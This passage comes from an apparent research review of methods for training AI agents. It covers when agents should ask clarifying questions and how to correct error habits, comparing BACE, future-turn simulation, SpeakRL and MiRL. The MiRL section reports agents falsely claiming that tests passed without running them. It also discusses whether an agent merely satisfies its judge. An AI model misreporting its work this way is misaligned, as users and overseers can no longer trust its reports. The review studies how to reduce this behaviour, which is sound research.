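The method also depends on a complete list of possible items and a scripted customer who always tells the truth. Because BACE removes every item that conflicts with a reply, one mistaken reply can permanently exclude the right item. If 5% of replies did this, the right item would be lost in about 10% of dialogues with two questions. Another version could lower the probability of conflicting items instead of removing them, much as Paek and Horvitz's system weighs possible intentions. For an open request such as booking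 a holiday, another model would first have to propose the list, and that list might omit what the traveller wants.

### Judging a question by what happens later

Another approach, used in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), is to simulate the rest of the conversation and reward a reply by its effects on those future turns. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi) uses a shorter horizon, taking the next exchange into account during preference training.

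Suppose an agent can guess the traveller's airport or ask for it. It simulates several continuations of each choice, with travellers who are equally likely to want Heathrow or Gatwick. Asking always leads to the right flight. The guess looks just as good if it happens to succeed in every continuation:

| Continuations per choice | Chance that the guess looks as good as asking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
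| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |

More continuations make the comparison more reliable but require more computation. For a conversation with six agent turns, two candidate replies per turn and three continuations per reply, the simulator has to run 36 continuations.

The simulated travellers must also want different airports. If the simulator always plays someone who wants Gatwick, guessing Gatwick succeeds in every continuation, and the agent can learn that guessing is unreliable only by comparing different tasks. A simulator that gives hints too freely would distort the rewards in other ways.

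The length of the simulation affects which questions look useful. A method that simulates only one exchange ahead could undervalue a question, such as whether a trip is for work, that is useful mainly for the follow-up it makes possible.

A model can also learn from whole simulated conversations. *STaR-GATE* fine-tunes a model on the conversations that scored best. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that this wastes information because it treats every discarded conversation alike. If three conversations earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, keeping only the best gives them weights of 1, 0 and 0. The standardised version of their method uses weights of about +1.11, +0.20 and −1.31, so the model also learns to avoid what happened in the worst one. In tests on question-answering datasets, they report large gains over fine-tuning on selected conversations.

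Having a judge score the question as soon as the agent asks it takes less compute. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent with GRPO on 25,000 synthetic dialogues about tasks such as booking restaurants. A language model scores each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The agent also earns a reward for writing its reasoning and its question in the required format, but none for completing the task.

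The success rate on MultiWOZ, a set of booking dialogues, rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, compared with 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.0. Acikgoz and colleagues report that the conversations didn't become longer.

This reward clearly risks making the agent ask too often. An output with both reasoning and a question earns the full format reward, while one without a question earns at most part of it. The agent must therefore learn when not to ask from the training dialogues, which mark where clarification is needed. A judge given only the question also can't assess whether the agent will use the answer.

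### Practising at the point of error

The methods so far mainly concern when an agent asks questions. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) address habits that include stopping without checking the work. They train a 4-billion-parameter agent that types commands to complete computer tasks, such as finding and moving duplicate photos. The agent has no user to consult.

The method starts by finding the agent's recurring errors. The agent attempts 2,017 tasks twice each, while a larger model reviews every step. When the larger model finds a bad step, it writes a replacement so that the attempt can continue and reveal later errors. Claude Opus 5 then sorts the 12,746 bad steps into types. Eight types account for 52.1% of them, and the most common is making false claims about tests, such as reporting that tests pass without having run them.

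Training then starts just before one of these errors. A program reruns the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the task and checks that each gives the same output. Only 219 of 640 selected starting points passed this check, because outputs often depend on factors such as the time or the network. The agent makes 16 attempts to finish the task from each starting point. An attempt earns 1 if it passes the task's tests and avoids the targeted error, as determined by a judge that reads the agent's next five steps. Otherwise it earns 0.

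Starting attempts in the situation where an error can occur gives the agent much more relevant practice. If the agent reached that situation in 5% of full attempts, a group of 16 attempts from the beginning would include it less than once on average, whereas all 16 would include it if they started there. If the agent then made the error 27% of the time, more than 99% of the groups starting there would contain at least one example of it.

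Tian and colleagues tested each part of the method with 189 training tasks. The two benchmarks are Terminal-Bench Lite, with 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, from the beginning | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Tasks with the targeted errors, from the beginning | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| Same tasks, starting just before an error | 45.3% | 18.0% |
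| Same, with a reward for passing the tests and avoiding the error | 51.8% | 21.3% |

Training on tasks selected because they contained the errors made the agent worse unless it also started from the right place. Those tasks were harder, and all 16 attempts failed in 42.9% of the groups, compared with 27.3% of the groups for randomly selected tasks.

TMax-4B, an agent trained from the same model on a pool of 14,600 tasks and rewarded only for passing the tests, scored 47.4% and 20.6%. MiRL used 35% as many training attempts. However, Tian and colleagues chose which saved version of their agent to report by its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, so that score is less independent. On the other benchmark, 16 further runs gave 21.1% for MiRL and 20.2% for TMax-4B, a difference of less than one task.

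MiRL's effect on habits is clearer. At starting points the agent hadn't seen in training, MiRL reduced the rate of false claims about tests from 26.7% to 8.1%, according to the judge used in training. With a different judge, the rate fell from 29.8% to 11.7%, so the agent probably hadn't just learned to satisfy the first judge. TMax-4B still made such claims 22.5% of the time according to the first judge and 28.4% according to the second. It also printed binary files as text more often than the untrained model (21.9% against 4.1%), although MiRL didn't reduce that error either.

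Unlike a subtracted penalty, this reward is 0 for every attempt that fails the tests, so GRPO can't magnify small differences in behaviour when a whole group fails. If every attempt passes, the reward depends only on the error. The method can't teach the agent to stop and report that it can't finish a task, because an attempt that avoids the error but fails the task earns nothing.

Tian and colleagues trained each version once, on one base model, so the size of these effects might differ in another run. The method might also work for over-asking, because a developer could restore the recorded messages to restart a conversation just before a needless question.

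### What each method needs

These methods depend on different kinds of help during training:

| Method | What it needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| InfoPO | A simulated user for conversations, and some attempts that already contain useful questions | About 1.63 times the usual training time |
| BACE | A complete list of possible goals, truthful replies, and a model that has imitated an ideal questioner | 18–19 hours, against about 3.4 for GRPO |
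| Future-turn rewards | A simulator that represents a realistic range of users | Several simulated continuations of each reply |
| SpeakRL | Dialogues that mark where clarification is needed, and a judge | A judge's score for each question |
| MiRL | Stronger models to label and correct errors, a judge, and tasks that can restart from the middle | Error analysis and judging during training |

MiRL cost $1,960 in total, while the two judge-based alternatives that Tian and colleagues trained on the same number of tasks cost $770 and $999. MiRL cost only 56% as much as TMax-4B because it needed far fewer training attempts.

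If developers can compute the ideal number of questions, imitation is the natural first choice. In the shopping game, it took 3.3 hours of training and came within 0.002 of BACE's reward. For most real requests, nobody can compute the ideal number of questions, so InfoPO or simulated future turns become more attractive because they don't need labelled questions. Both depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

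Of these methods, only BACE was trained with an explicit penalty for each question. InfoPO discourages questions that bring less information than other turns, but it doesn't compare that information with the user's effort. A developer could add a per-question penalty to InfoPO, but would then have to check that the agent didn't stop asking before it had learned to use the replies.
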